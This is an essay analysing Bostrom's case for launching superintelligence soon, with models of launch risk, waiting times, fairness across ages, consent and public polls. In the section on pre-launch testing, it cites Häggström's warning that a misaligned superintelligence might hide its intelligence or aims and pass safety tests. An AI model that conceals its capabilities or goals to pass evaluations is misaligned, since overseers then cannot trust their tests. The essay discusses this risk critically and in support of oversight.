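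Singer's method has another strange result. When the population is constant, total happiness depends only on how happy people are at each moment, not on how long each person lives. A full world would lose nothing if everyone died painlessly at 40, as long as a baby replaced each of them and people were just as happy on average. Anyone who thinks death is bad because of what it takes from the person who dies will find this hard to believe.

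Blackford (2007), in *Double your life span*, objects that there is nobody to feel sorry for in the world with the drug, because everyone who takes it is better off and the people who were never born do not suffer. He adds in a piece for IEET (2009) that a benevolent person wants the lives people actually lead to go well, not the largest possible sum of happiness. He imagines a kind god choosing between a billion people who each have a happiness of 6 and six billion who each have a happiness of 1.5. Blackford thinks the god would create the smaller world, even though the larger one has 50% more total happiness.

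This is a good reason to doubt that totals are all that matters, but Blackford's own rule has problems too. The drug would clearly benefit people alive when it arrives. After a few generations, however, the people living in a world with the drug would not be the same people who would have lived without it, so it would be wrong to say the drug had made them better off. And if only the quality of each life counts, a world of a thousand blissful people would be better than one of eight billion who are merely very happy. Philosophers disagree widely about how to count people who may never exist, and Singer's example does not settle the question.

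One can also dispute Singer's facts. If the extra years were as happy as the earlier ones, the totals would be equal, and if they were even slightly happier, the drug would be better by Singer's own method. Walker (2007), in *Superlongevity and utilitarianism*, cites research in which people were happiest, on average, late in life, and argues that the happiest people would be the most likely to take the drug. This is encouraging, but the research doesn't include anyone aged 130. Kazez (2010), in *More Kids, Please*, points to a drawback that Blackford overlooks. If couples have one child instead of two, parents miss raising a second child and children grow up without siblings, which might make even the first 75 years less happy. If happiness were half a point lower throughout life, each person who took the drug would still have 600 units, compared with 375 without it, but the total would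 fall to 600 billion.

Singer's most doubtful assumption is that giving one person extra years leaves no room for somebody else. In Gavrilov and Gavrilova's projection for Sweden, couples have the same number of children whether or not they age, so the treatment adds years of life without preventing any births. Singer's argument would apply only if longer lives made the world so crowded that governments had to limit births. That could happen eventually, particularly if people kept having children for centuries, but it is a long way off in countries with shrinking populations.

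Singer later became friendlier to research on ageing. In 2012 he called it a better bet than many areas of medicine that receive more funding, because even a small chance of success could bring enormous benefits. He also gave a reason to prefer fewer, longer lives to more short ones: only people who have been born can know what death takes from them.

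## How much AI risk would people now alive have reason to accept for much longer lives?

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would end ageing, developing it a year sooner would save most of the people who would otherwise die that year. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen makes a harsh version of this argument in "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023). He writes that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that if people stop an AI from existing, the deaths it could have prevented are a form of murder.

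"Murder" is a strange word for delaying superintelligence. A drug regulator who asks for another year of trials isn't murdering the patients who may die waiting, because she is trying to find out whether the drug would kill others. Still, anyone who wants to delay superintelligence should take into account both the deaths that happen in the meantime and launch risk, the probability that deploying superintelligence kills everyone.

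Delaying the end of ageing by a year would lead to roughly 56 million more deaths, not counting the 5.6 million or so people a year who would die even without ageing. With eight billion people alive, each percentage point of launch risk adds 80 million deaths on average. Counting lives alone, a year's delay is therefore worthwhile if it lowers launch risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points, for example from 20% to 19%.

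### Launch now or never

Bostrom counts years of life instead of deaths. He prefers his comparison with surgery to the more common one with Russian roulette, because someone who refuses to play roulette is safe.

His simplest test compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. World life expectancy at birth is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30, so he assumes people now alive have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch they would have 1,400. If the launch kills everyone with probability *x*, they can expect (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%. If success would give people only 60 years, *x* would have to be below 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

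More generally, the highest acceptable risk is one minus the ratio of the value of the life people can expect without a launch to the value of the life they can expect after a successful one. If life after success would be both longer and twice as good, the second value doubles, and the limits rise to 99% and 67%.

Discounting has a much larger effect. If people care 3% less about each year than about the year before it, a year of life a century from now counts for about 5% of a year today, and most of the 1,400 years hardly matter. If *m* is the yearly chance of death, the value of the remaining life is 1/(*m* + 0.03) instead of 1/*m*. The remaining life is then worth 18 years before the launch, when *m* is 1/40, and 33 years after a success, when *m* is 1/1,400. The highest acceptable risk falls to 1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03)/(1/40 + 0.03), or 44%.

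| Assumptions | Highest acceptable risk if success gives 1,400 years | If success gives 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 97% | 33% |
| Life after success is twice as good | 99% | 67% |
| 3% yearly discount | 44% | 15% |
| 3% yearly discount, and life is twice as good | 72% | 58% |

McMahan's view that people have weaker connections to their distant future selves leads to a similar result. It doesn't rely on caring less about a year just because it is far away, which may seem irrational. In the earlier example, where the connection halved every 50 years, a 30-year-old's future was worth 35 present years without a cure and 69 with one. On this view, she should accept a risk of up to 49%.

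The limit stays high even if the cure is doubtful. If a safe superintelligence had only a one-in-ten chance of ending ageing, and otherwise left people with their remaining 40 years, they could still expect an average of 176 more years after a successful launch, and the limit would be 77%. The test also treats every failure as death. Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals might not kill everyone, so people could accept a higher probability of building such a system than of extinction. But some failures, such as permanent servitude, could be worse than death. If such a future would be as bad as success would be good, each percentage point of its probability counts twice as much as a point of extinction risk.

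If we count only years of life, launching superintelligence is better than never having it, even at very high risk. But that is rarely the choice people face, because most of those who want to delay superintelligence would like to launch it later, when it is safer.

### How long to wait

Suppose launch risk is 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year lowers the risk to 45%, which raises people's chance of surviving the launch by 5 percentage points. In Bostrom's model, each person also has a 2.5% chance of dying during that year. This lowers their overall chance of survival by only about 1.25 points, because half of those who die would not have survived the launch anyway. They should therefore wait. If launch risk has already fallen to 10%, another year lowers it by just one point, while deaths during that year reduce the chance of survival by 2.25 points, so they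 should launch.

The best time to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal. Let *p* be the launch risk, *r* the rate at which it falls, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ the yearly chances of death before and after a successful launch. Waiting for a short time gains people *r* × *p* and costs them *m*₀ × (1 − *p*), per year of waiting. They also live through the waiting time itself, which adds a small benefit of *m*₁ when measured against the long life that success would bring. Setting *rp* + *m*₁ equal to *m*₀(1 − *p*) gives

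*p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*).

If the risk falls by 10% a year, *r* is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the formula gives 0.0243/0.130, or about 19%. People should launch once the risk has fallen to that level. If the risk starts at 50%, this takes ln(0.50/0.186)/0.105, or about nine years. If it starts at 20%, it takes about eight months.

| Yearly fall in launch risk | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 20% | At 50% | At 95% |
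|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 10% | 19% | 8 months | 9 years | 15 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

Bostrom's table gives 14.3 years in the case where his formula gives 31, which looks like a copying error. The other figures agree. The longest waits come when safety progress is moderately fast, because slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extreme, and fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary.

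Waiting makes a large difference even when an immediate launch passes the first test. At a starting risk of 50%, launching immediately gives each person a 50% chance of a very long life. If they wait nine years, about a fifth of them die first, but the rest have an 81% chance of surviving the launch, so each person's overall chance of a very long life is 64%.

The number of years at stake hardly affects the best launch date. If success gave people a million years instead of 1,400, they should launch at a risk of 19.2% instead of 18.6%. A longer life makes it worse to die before the launch, but also worse to die in a failed one. So nobody can justify hurrying just by imagining a longer or happier future. With a 3% discount rate and risk falling by 10% a year, it is best to launch when the risk reaches 15%. That threshold rises to 25% if life after success is twice as good, but it never exceeds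 34%, however good the future is.

### Hurrying first and pausing later

Bostrom expects safety researchers to learn most when they can study the system they are about to deploy, so he separates the time before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. In his examples, once AGI exists, launch risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months and 25% for the following year. After that it falls by 5% or 10% a year for five years, and then by 2% a year.

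On this schedule, the first 1.3 years of a pause remove nearly half of the launch risk. A 20% risk falls to about 10%, and a 50% risk to 26%. If AGI existed today and the third period brought progress of 5% a year, Bostrom finds that people should pause for 1.3 years in both cases. If the risk started at 80%, they should pause for 6.3 years. Both pauses end exactly when he assumes progress slows down, so the results depend heavily on his schedule. He chose it for illustration, and nobody has measured how fast launch risk would fall.

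Bostrom also asks what people should do if they could speed up the development of AGI. Suppose it is five years away and risk falls by 5% a year until then. At starting risks of 20% and 50%, they should build it immediately, if they can, and then pause for 1.3 years. He summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In his model, the only drawback of hurrying is losing the safety work people would have done in those five years. In practice, a rushed project might also build a more dangerous system, which would weaken the case for speed.

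The pause could be hard to arrange. Bostrom prefers that the leading developer pause while it is ahead, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months, shorter than most of the pauses he recommends. A longer pause would need competitors or governments to agree. He warns that a government ban could push the work into military programmes or less careful countries, or could become permanent. If computers and algorithms kept improving during a ban, AI might also advance suddenly and dangerously once the ban ended.

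Developers could use the pause to test the system. In another of Bostrom's models, nobody knows the launch risk when AGI arrives. It is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%, so the average is 50%. Researchers run a test each time their work has removed another fifth of the risk, and the chance that the system fails equals its current launch risk. If they could run one test at the start, a pass would lower the average risk from 50% to about 20%, because the most dangerous systems would probably have failed. A failure would raise it to 80%.

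It then makes sense to launch early after good results and wait longer after bad ones. In one example, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises launch risk from 15% to 17%. In another, testing leads people to wait longer and accept less risk. Testing always helps in the model, but never by more than 4%.

Real tests might help even less than those in Bostrom's model, where a system with a 95% launch risk fails 95% of its tests. Haggstrom warns in *Full speed ahead!*, an essay criticising Bostrom and Amodei, that a misaligned superintelligence would probably hide its intelligence or its aims. A system that recognised the tests could pass them however dangerous it was.

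### Far more deaths than in the real world

All these waiting times depend on how many people die during the wait. Bostrom assumes everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, because that gives an average of 40 remaining years. In a population of eight billion, that would mean about 550,000 deaths a day. The real number, which he quotes himself, is 170,000 a day, or about 0.75% of people a year.

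The two figures differ because the model uses a constant death rate, whereas most people now alive are fairly young and will die several decades from now. In the model, 22% of them die within ten years, but the real figure is likely to be about 8%. The constant rate doesn't affect the 97% limit, which depends only on the average number of years left. But it makes the initial harm from waiting look about three times as large as it would be.

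Bostrom does not discuss the difference, so the following figures are not his. With a death rate of 0.75% and a yearly fall in launch risk of 10%, the formula gives (0.0075 − 0.0007)/(0.0075 + 0.105), or 6%. This replaces his 19%. The figure would rise over time, because people now alive will die at a higher rate as they age. If their yearly death rate rose steadily from 0.75% to 1.2% over 20 years, which is a rough guess, the best waiting times would be:

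| Launch risk today | With a constant 2.5% death rate | With death rates closer to real ones |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | none | none |
| 20% | 8 months | 9 years |
| 50% | 9 years | 16 years |
| 80% | 14 years | 20 years |

The correction also weakens the advice to hurry. In the example with AGI five years away and a starting risk of 50%, building it immediately and then pausing would mean launching at a risk of 26%, while taking five years to build it would lower the risk to 20%. About 4% of people would die during those years, but more people would still live to see a success if nobody hurried. With a 3% discount and a future that is twice as good, the two plans are about equally good.

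If later years are discounted, someone who is sure to live another 40 years loses more by dying today than someone whose chance of death stays the same every year, because more of the first person's years come soon. If everyone had exactly 40 years left, the 44% risk limit for an immediate launch would fall to 28%. Real populations fall between these two cases.

Bostrom's comparison with surgery has the same weakness. His heart patient can expect to live only a few more months without the operation. If she has six months left on average, her death rate is about 200% a year, and by the timing formula she should have the operation at any risk below 95%, even if surgeons improve by 10% a year. Some people alive today are in her position, but the average person has decades to wait for AI to become safer.

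Waiting could also be more dangerous than the 0.75% figure suggests. Bostrom thinks AI systems just short of AGI could help people make biological weapons or set off a major war. If such dangers added half a percentage point to the yearly death rate, people should launch when the risk is 10% instead of 6%. If safety progress were slower, with launch risk falling by only 1% a year, they should launch at any risk below 39%.

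The same reasoning applies if what matters is the survival of humanity and not of each person, except that individual deaths are then no reason to hurry. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) finds that the best time to deploy is when the proportional gain in the chance of success from waiting another year equals the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. If that risk were 0.1% a year and deployment risk fell by 10% a year, humanity should wait until deployment risk was below 1%.

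### Staying alive while waiting

People would also lose less by waiting if they could live longer without superintelligence. If ordinary medicine and specialised AI halved the death rate, the launch point of 6% would fall to about 3%. Bostrom accepts this in principle. He says that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching AGI, since most people could expect to live that long.

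He models an even more extreme case, in which the death rate falls to 1 in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists but before anyone deploys it. With AGI available today and an 80% starting risk, the best pause then rises from 6.3 years to 18 at a 3% discount rate, or to 34 at 1.5%. With a 20% starting risk and a 3% discount rate, it stays at 1.3 years. But he never estimates how likely any such breakthrough is, so it doesn't affect his main results, which are about people who can escape ageing only through superintelligence.

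Bostrom gives this possibility little weight because new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach people all over the world, so he doubts that AI systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly. His doubt is plausible, and the history of rentosertib supports it. But a superintelligence's treatments would also need trials, and his main model assumes that everyone gets the full benefit on the day of the launch. If treatments would be slow to arrive after a launch, that delay is just as much a reason for researchers to start testing now what specialised AI can find.

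Brain preservation would be another way to wait. Cryonics companies already offer to freeze the dead. A newer method first fixes the brain with chemicals, which preserves its fine structure but means that it can't simply be warmed up and restarted. In 2018 a team won a prize from the Brain Preservation Foundation, an American non-profit, for preserving a pig's brain so well that the connections between its cells were traceable under an electron microscope. One of the team's leaders co-founded Nectome, the company Altman signed up with.

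Nobody has revived a preserved person, and experts disagree about whether it will ever be possible. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) asked 312 neuroscientists how likely it was that long-term memories could in principle be recovered from a preserved brain, and the typical estimate was about 40%.

Even a modest chance of reviving people from preserved brains would affect when to launch superintelligence. Suppose everyone who died during the wait had their brain preserved, with a 40% chance of waking up after a successful launch. Only 60% of those deaths would be permanent, and the launch point would fall from 6% to about 3.4%. A failed launch would presumably destroy the preserved brains, so the people preserved would also benefit if others took longer to make superintelligence safe.

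Preservation could currently help very few people. Only several hundred have had their bodies or brains preserved, and most people who die this year will not have the chance. Even if the method worked, it might not save the people preserved. Doctors would probably have to scan a chemically fixed brain and run a copy as software, and McMahan would not count the copy as the same person.

### Why longer lives can justify more risk than greater wealth

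The economist Charles Jones studied a similar choice in "The A.I. Dilemma" (2024). He first asked how long a society should run an AI that makes everyone richer but has a constant yearly chance of killing them all.

With inputs like those Jones uses, AI makes people 10% richer each year, the chance of extinction is 1% a year, and people value a year of life at six times their yearly consumption. If they continue with AI for another year, they gain 10% of a year's consumption and have an expected loss of 6% (1% of six years' consumption), so they should go on. As they get richer, extra money matters less to them and staying alive matters more. They should stop when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

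When they reach that point depends on how quickly extra money loses its value, which economists measure by a number called relative risk aversion:

| Relative risk aversion | Value of each doubling of income, compared with the one before | Years of AI before stopping | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the same | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | half | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | a quarter | 2.4 | 2% |

So people who differ only in how much they value greater wealth would accept very different risks. Someone in the first row would accept a one-in-three risk of death to become 55 times as rich, while someone in the second row would stop taking the risk after becoming 57% richer.

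Bostrom notes that in Jones's results, people accept much more risk if AI also lowers the death rate. A simpler calculation, which is not Jones's own, shows why. Suppose AI could immediately make everyone as rich as they could ever want to be. For people in the second row, this would make a year of life only a sixth better, so they should accept a risk of at most 14%. For people in the third row, the limit is 8%. If AI also doubled the time they had left, the limits would rise to 57% and 54%. They rise this much because a very rich person has little use for more money, but in this calculation each extra year of life is worth as much to her as the one before.

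That assumption is doubtful too. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, so he runs his models again with a relative risk aversion of 0.26 for years of life, a typical figure from health economics research. This makes fairly little difference. For example, someone facing a 50% launch risk that falls by 10% a year should wait 8.4 years instead of 6.7, given a 3% discount and a future that is twice as good.

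But a risk aversion of 0.26 is very mild. With that level of risk aversion, a person with 40 years left would reject a coin toss between immediate death and 80 more years, as most people would, but would accept one between immediate death and 105 more years. Health economists estimated the figure from choices about ordinary lifespans, so it may not hold for lives of many centuries.

A stronger aversion would change the results much more. Suppose each further 40 years is worth half as much to a person as the 40 before. Then an endless life is worth only twice as much as the 40 years she can already expect, so she should accept a launch risk of at most 50%. If each further 40 years is worth a tenth as much, the limit is 10%.

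The extreme case is someone who thinks a life of about 70 years is enough. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and argues that the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that often come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients over 80, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. This is good evidence that old people still value their lives. But it also suggests that people are reluctant to trade even a little of their remaining time for something much better, and it doesn't show that they would risk all of it for a thousand more years.

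### Would people accept the bet?

Haggstrom thinks most people would refuse even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in exchange for a life of 1,000 years. He suggests they would think the question itself was mad. If he is right, calculations that support taking much higher risks do not describe what most people want.

Haggstrom is guessing how people would answer, and a first reaction to a strange offer is weak evidence of what someone would choose after thinking about it. Patients accept dangerous operations once doctors explain what will happen without surgery. A defender of Bostrom could say that people who refused would be mistaken about their own interests. Haggstrom expects this reply and calls it paternalism. He doesn't reject all paternalism, but he objects to giving people very long lives when doing so carries a 95% chance that everyone dies.

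Some people would refuse the risk because they care about more than their own survival. Bostrom thinks concern for others roughly cancels out, since old people may want to wait for their grandchildren's sake and young people may want to hurry for their grandparents' sake. That is reasonable for relatives who are already alive, but it leaves out anyone who would give up their own chance of a thousand years to make sure that humanity continues after them. Bostrom told critics that he doesn't endorse counting only existing people as his overall view, but thinks it may be part of a better one. Someone who gave that view only partial weight would accept less launch risk than these calculations allow.

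## Who would bear that risk, and who may decide to take it?

The average person in Bostrom's calculations has 40 years left to live. At the death rates used earlier, an 80-year-old woman has about nine years left and a 20-year-old has about 60. Launching superintelligence could therefore be a good bet for the 80-year-old and a bad one for the 20-year-old, but it would expose both to the risk.

### A better bet at 80 than at 20

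The test for choosing between an immediate launch and no launch at all can be applied to one person as well as to the average. With a 3% discount, the 80-year-old should accept a risk of up to 1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03)/(1/9 + 0.03), or 78%. For the 20-year-old, 1/60 replaces 1/9 and the limit falls to 34%. If the risk were 50%, then after discounting, the older woman would gain about nine years from an immediate launch and the younger one would lose about five.

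They also disagree about how long to wait. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the timing formula gives:

| Years left | Highest acceptable risk, now or never | Launch once risk is down to | Wait if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 78% | 45% | 1 year |
| 40 | 44% | 15% | 11 years |
| 60 | 34% | 10% | 15 years |

The real gap is probably wider. In the table, each person's chance of dying stays the same from year to year, but a healthy 20-year-old already has about the death rate that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would give everyone, so she loses almost nothing by waiting until she starts to age. If death rates rise with age according to Gompertz's law, the older woman should wait about three years and the younger one about 29, by which time the risk would be little more than 2%.

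Bostrom argues that poverty and illness, like old age, raise the risk worth accepting, because people whose lives are going badly have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. For someone with 40 years left, the highest acceptable risk is 72% if success would make life twice as good, and 86% if it would make life four times as good.

Bostrom argues that the poor have less time to wait, on average, than the rich. Life expectancy at birth can be more than 25 years lower in the poorest countries than in the richest. The gap narrows considerably when he compares how long people now alive have left, because poor countries have younger populations, but it doesn't disappear. His argument assumes that the poor would get the benefits promptly. If a cure reached them as slowly as AIDS drugs did, they would face the launch risk on the same day as everyone else but wait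 years longer to benefit.

Bostrom combines these differences with prioritarianism, the view that a benefit counts for more when it goes to someone worse off. If the old, the sick and the poor are worse off, and they would gain most from haste, then giving them priority favours an earlier launch. He doesn't estimate how much earlier, but a society of just the two women gives a rough idea. If their interests count equally, the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch is 56%. It rises to 64% if the older woman is worse off and her interests count double, but falls to 49% if the younger woman is worse off and hers count double.

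### Seventy years for everyone first

An 80-year-old has less time left than a 20-year-old, but she has already had 60 more years of life. The "fair innings" argument, named after a turn at batting in cricket, holds that everyone has a claim to a normal span, often put at 70 years, and that people who have had theirs should give way to people who haven't. John Harris discussed the argument in *The Value of Life* (1985), and the health economist Alan Williams developed a version of it in 1997. Both were writing about how to share out healthcare.

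Applied to superintelligence, the argument favours delay. A failed launch would deprive billions of young people of a normal lifespan, which an 80-year-old has already had. The young therefore have the stronger claim, and they are the ones who benefit from waiting.

Bostrom distinguishes this argument from the "full cup" view, on which years beyond about 70 add little to a person's life. Suppose that only years before 70 count and that life after a launch is no better than now. Without a launch, a 20-year-old can expect to live about 47.2 of the 50 years before she turns 70. If a successful launch cut her death rate to 0.07% a year, she could expect to live 49.1 of them. She should then accept a launch risk of at most 1 − 47.2/49.1, or about 4%, compared with 96% if every year counted equally. On these assumptions, the 80-year-old would have nothing at stake. Bostrom agrees that on the full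 cup view the best launch date would be significantly later.

His main reply is that superintelligence might remove the illness and loneliness that make old age unattractive. The study of hospital patients over 80 also suggests that outsiders undervalue late years. The people who made decisions for the patients overestimated how much of their remaining time the patients would give up for better health. A year later, the surviving patients were willing to give up even less.

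That is a good answer to someone who thinks life after 70 is worth little. It doesn't answer the fair innings argument, because someone can make that argument and still accept that a year at 85 may be wonderful. A man who gives a child the last place in a lifeboat needn't think his own remaining years are worthless.

Bostrom gives another example against counting the years people have already had. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old both have a genetic disease that will kill them at 30, and there is only one dose of a drug that would let either live to 50. He thinks the 10-year-old has no stronger claim to it. This seems right, but both patients would otherwise die at the same age, so the example doesn't test the fair innings argument. Suppose instead that a 20-year-old and an 80-year-old will both die this year without the drug, and the one dose would give either of them another ten years. Most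 people would give it to the 20-year-old.

Bostrom finds it more plausible to compare total lifespans, so that the worse off are those who will have had the shortest lives. It is unclear whether this strengthens the case for haste. At today's death rates, a 20-year-old will live to about 79 on average and an 80-year-old to about 89, so the young are worse off. Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion for rich countries. He assumes that life expectancy will keep rising at its recent pace, in which case people now around 80 would have the shortest total lives. But medicine would have to add more than ten years to the 20-year-old's life for that to be true, and Olshansky's data show progress slowing. For poor countries, where many children still die in infancy, Bostrom says the answer isn't obvious.

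A cure for ageing that came without superintelligence would strengthen his argument. If it arrived in 30 years, people who died before then would have had very short lives compared with those who survived, and would have a strong claim to priority. The fair innings argument might then also support his position instead of opposing it. Bostrom notes that if people normally lived to 500, the lifespan everyone could claim would presumably rise to match, and a woman who died at 80 just before the cure would have missed most of it.

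### Killing 97% of people so that 3% can live

In a footnote, Bostrom says that launch risk can also mean the expected fraction of humanity that dies. One critic thinks this second meaning undermines the paper's whole argument. Suppose a superintelligence would certainly kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person could expect 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 more years, compared with 40 today. The simple test therefore favours killing about 7.8 billion people so that 240 million can have very long lives, and it scores this plan the same as a 97% chance that everyone dies.

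In Bostrom's more complicated models, launching is worthwhile only at lower risks, but the objection still applies. A launch with a 19% risk scores the same as a plan to kill 1.5 billion people.

He has replied that the simple test was meant to show only that a launch would raise life expectancy, not that a 97% risk is acceptable. He also thinks there may be a moral difference between killing people and allowing technology to progress. He points out that the killing would leave some people dead and others with a thousand years to live, while a shared gamble would put everyone in the same position.

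The first reply is fair, though it means that passing the test is not enough to justify a launch. The second is weaker, because developers who launch a system they believe could kill everyone are doing more than allowing progress. The third gives equal outcomes so much weight that, oddly, it would be an improvement for the superintelligence to kill the last 240 million people as well. The critic adds that anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should prefer the plan with survivors.

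Harris had described a similar case in "The Survival Lottery" (1975). Whenever one person's organs could save two or more dying patients, a computer would pick a healthy person at random, and doctors would kill him and give the patients his organs. Everyone could expect to live longer under this scheme, yet most people think it would be murder. So a policy can raise everyone's life expectancy and still be wrong.

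The philosopher John Rawls objected that adding up benefits in this way ignores that people are separate. If we only add up years, one person who gains 1,360 makes up for 34 people who lose 40 each, but those 34 get nothing in return for their deaths. The objection has less force against a shared gamble, in which everyone who might die might also benefit, but it regains some force when people's chances are as unequal as those of the two women. At a launch risk of 50%, going ahead would serve their interests on average, but the younger woman would be taking the risk mainly for the older one's benefit.

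### A patient can refuse

Bostrom's heart patient decides whether to risk her own life and nobody else's. Her surgeon tells her the risks, and she can say no. The same principle lets people take very large risks. Since 2018, American federal law has allowed people with life-threatening illnesses to seek drugs that have passed only a first safety trial. But a dying man may not put such a drug in his town's water supply, even if everyone in the town has the same disease and would probably benefit.

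Patients can also learn from the results of earlier patients, whereas a launch would expose everyone to the risk at once. If eight billion people separately had an operation with a 10% death rate, about 800 million would die, the same expected number of deaths as in a single launch with a 10% risk of killing everyone. But if people had the operation at different times, those who waited could see how the first patients did, and surgeons could stop if the risk turned out to be 60%.

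*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) begins with a taxi driver who finds a bridge starting to lift and asks his passengers, a family of three, whether he should try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The passengers would refuse, but Häggström argues that the driver at least asks, whereas Sam Altman has asked hardly any of the eight billion people whom OpenAI's models might endanger. A cure for ageing is worth far more than five minutes, which makes people more likely to agree to the risk, but there is still reason to ask them.

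A small group has taken such a risk at least once. Before the first nuclear test in July 1945, Manhattan Project physicists considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They thought it very unlikely, and they were right about the physics, but the test went ahead in secret and nobody outside the project had a say in it.

Häggström takes up a problem from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson about getting consent from everyone affected by a large project. If each person can veto it, almost no such project will go ahead. Without a veto, people have no way to opt out, so they haven't given informed consent in the medical sense. Häggström concludes that societies need democratic consent instead, and he wants elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *Full speed ahead!* he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's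 population and complains that Bostrom never mentions consent.

A majority vote would still bind some people to a decision they opposed. It would also favour younger adults. Only about one person in fifty is over 80, so the people with most to gain from haste would have very few votes, and children, who have most to lose, would have none.

Waiting also affects people who haven't agreed to it. If a healthy 20-year-old could veto a launch, she could block the only thing that might save someone who is dying. Bostrom worries that the people in charge might never be very old or very sick, and so might always prefer to wait a few more decades. Once those decades had passed, new people would be in charge, with their own reasons for delay. He expects competition to prevent endless delay unless one developer or international body controls the decision.

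The two kinds of harm still differ. The dying person has a strong claim to any treatment that others can give her without endangering themselves, but it is much less clear that she has a claim to one that might kill them. Someone who will die without a donated kidney can't demand that a stranger undergo an operation with a 10% chance of killing him.

When several companies can each decide alone to take a risk, the total risk may be higher than any of them would accept. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, humanity would have less than a 50% chance of surviving 35 releases.

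Mistakes add up in the same way. Suppose ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly judging that a dangerous system is safe to launch. If their judgements are independent, the chance that at least one of them launches is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Bostrom and two colleagues called this the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper. It is a good reason for developers not to act on their own estimates of an acceptable risk, even if each wants what is best for everyone.

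### Do people want the prize?

Public opinion polls give some idea of whether people would agree, though they can't replace consent. The most recent polls suggest that most people want good health more than very long lives.

In a survey of 1,000 American adults that National Geographic commissioned and published in August 2026, 64% said they would take a shorter life free of physical and mental decline over a longer one with frailty (McKeever, 2026, *Exclusive Survey Shows What Americans Would Give Up for a Longer Life*). People who stopped ageing wouldn't face that choice, and 61% said they would stop their biological age at a particular year if they could. 41% agreed that lives beyond 150 would benefit society, and a quarter disagreed. Told that new treatments might cause cancer or uncontrolled cell growth, 48% wanted trials to go ahead only with extreme caution, and 13% wanted them to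 move fast.

In the same month, YouGov asked about 2,000 German adults how old they would like to become if they felt largely healthy. Cash-online's *Yougov-Studie* reports an average answer of 91, compared with the 82 they expected to reach. Only 23% wanted to reach 100 or more. A 50-year-old who matches these averages expects to live another 32 years and wants another 41. If she would get nothing from living past 91, the highest risk she should accept for an immediate launch is 1 − 32/41, or 22%.

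In Russia, ФОМ's *Увеличение продолжительности жизни* reported in July 2026 that 68% of adults either saw no advantage in living to 120 or 150, or gave no answer. The figure combines the two groups, so it can't show how many people dislike the idea.

In a French poll of 1,005 adults in May 2026, 56% said they would not want to live beyond 150 in good health if this became possible, according to Benin Web TV's *Sondage : vivre jusqu’à 150 ans ?*. In the same poll, 71% thought such long lives would be bad for humanity, and 49% would ban the technology outright. One of the poll's sponsors was the publisher of a new book on extreme longevity, so the results call for some caution.

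The French answers by age don't fit well with Bostrom's account, on which people over 65 should be the keenest. Only 33% of them wanted to live past 150, compared with 54% of those aged 35 to 49. Bostrom's general reply is that what people say they want may differ from what is in their interest. They may doubt that life after superintelligence would be good, for example, or worry about their grandchildren. Some of the older French people may also have pictured another 80 years of being old, despite what the question said about health. Still, a developer who launched early for the sake of the old would be acting for people most of whom say they don't want to live that long.

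Polls about AI usually ask about its benefits and dangers separately. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* describes a poll of 3,008 registered American voters in May and June 2026. Although 27% thought AI was likely to make humanity extinct, only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. According to Research!America's *As AI becomes mainstream public opinion shifts*, another American poll that year made people choose between two statements: 43% agreed that AI has tremendous potential to improve life, and 49% that it presents significant risks. But the risks mentioned were lost jobs, lost privacy and data abuse, which are hardly comparable to extinction.

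In late 2025 Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, and Coinlive reports that 48% put curing cancer or Alzheimer's among their top three uses for AI. Only 15% trusted AI companies to steer the technology, and 71% wanted the government involved in overseeing it. Android Central's *Poll shows most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day* describes an October 2025 poll in which 60% thought AI was likely to help solve problems such as curing cancer. Many people therefore expect both the benefit and the disaster, but the pollsters didn't ask whether the benefit was worth the disaster.

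Polls find much less support for building more powerful AI. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) found that most of 2,000 American adults did not support developing human-level AI until it was proven safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for restrictions on AI, but less partisan polling had similar results. In *my hobby running deranged surveys*, a set of informal online polls of 200 to 500 Americans each, 6% thought building superintelligent AI was a good idea and 75% thought it was a bad one. Support doubled to 12% when the question was about AI that repeatedly improves itself. Many researchers think superintelligence would come about this way, so some people were probably reacting to the words more than to the idea.

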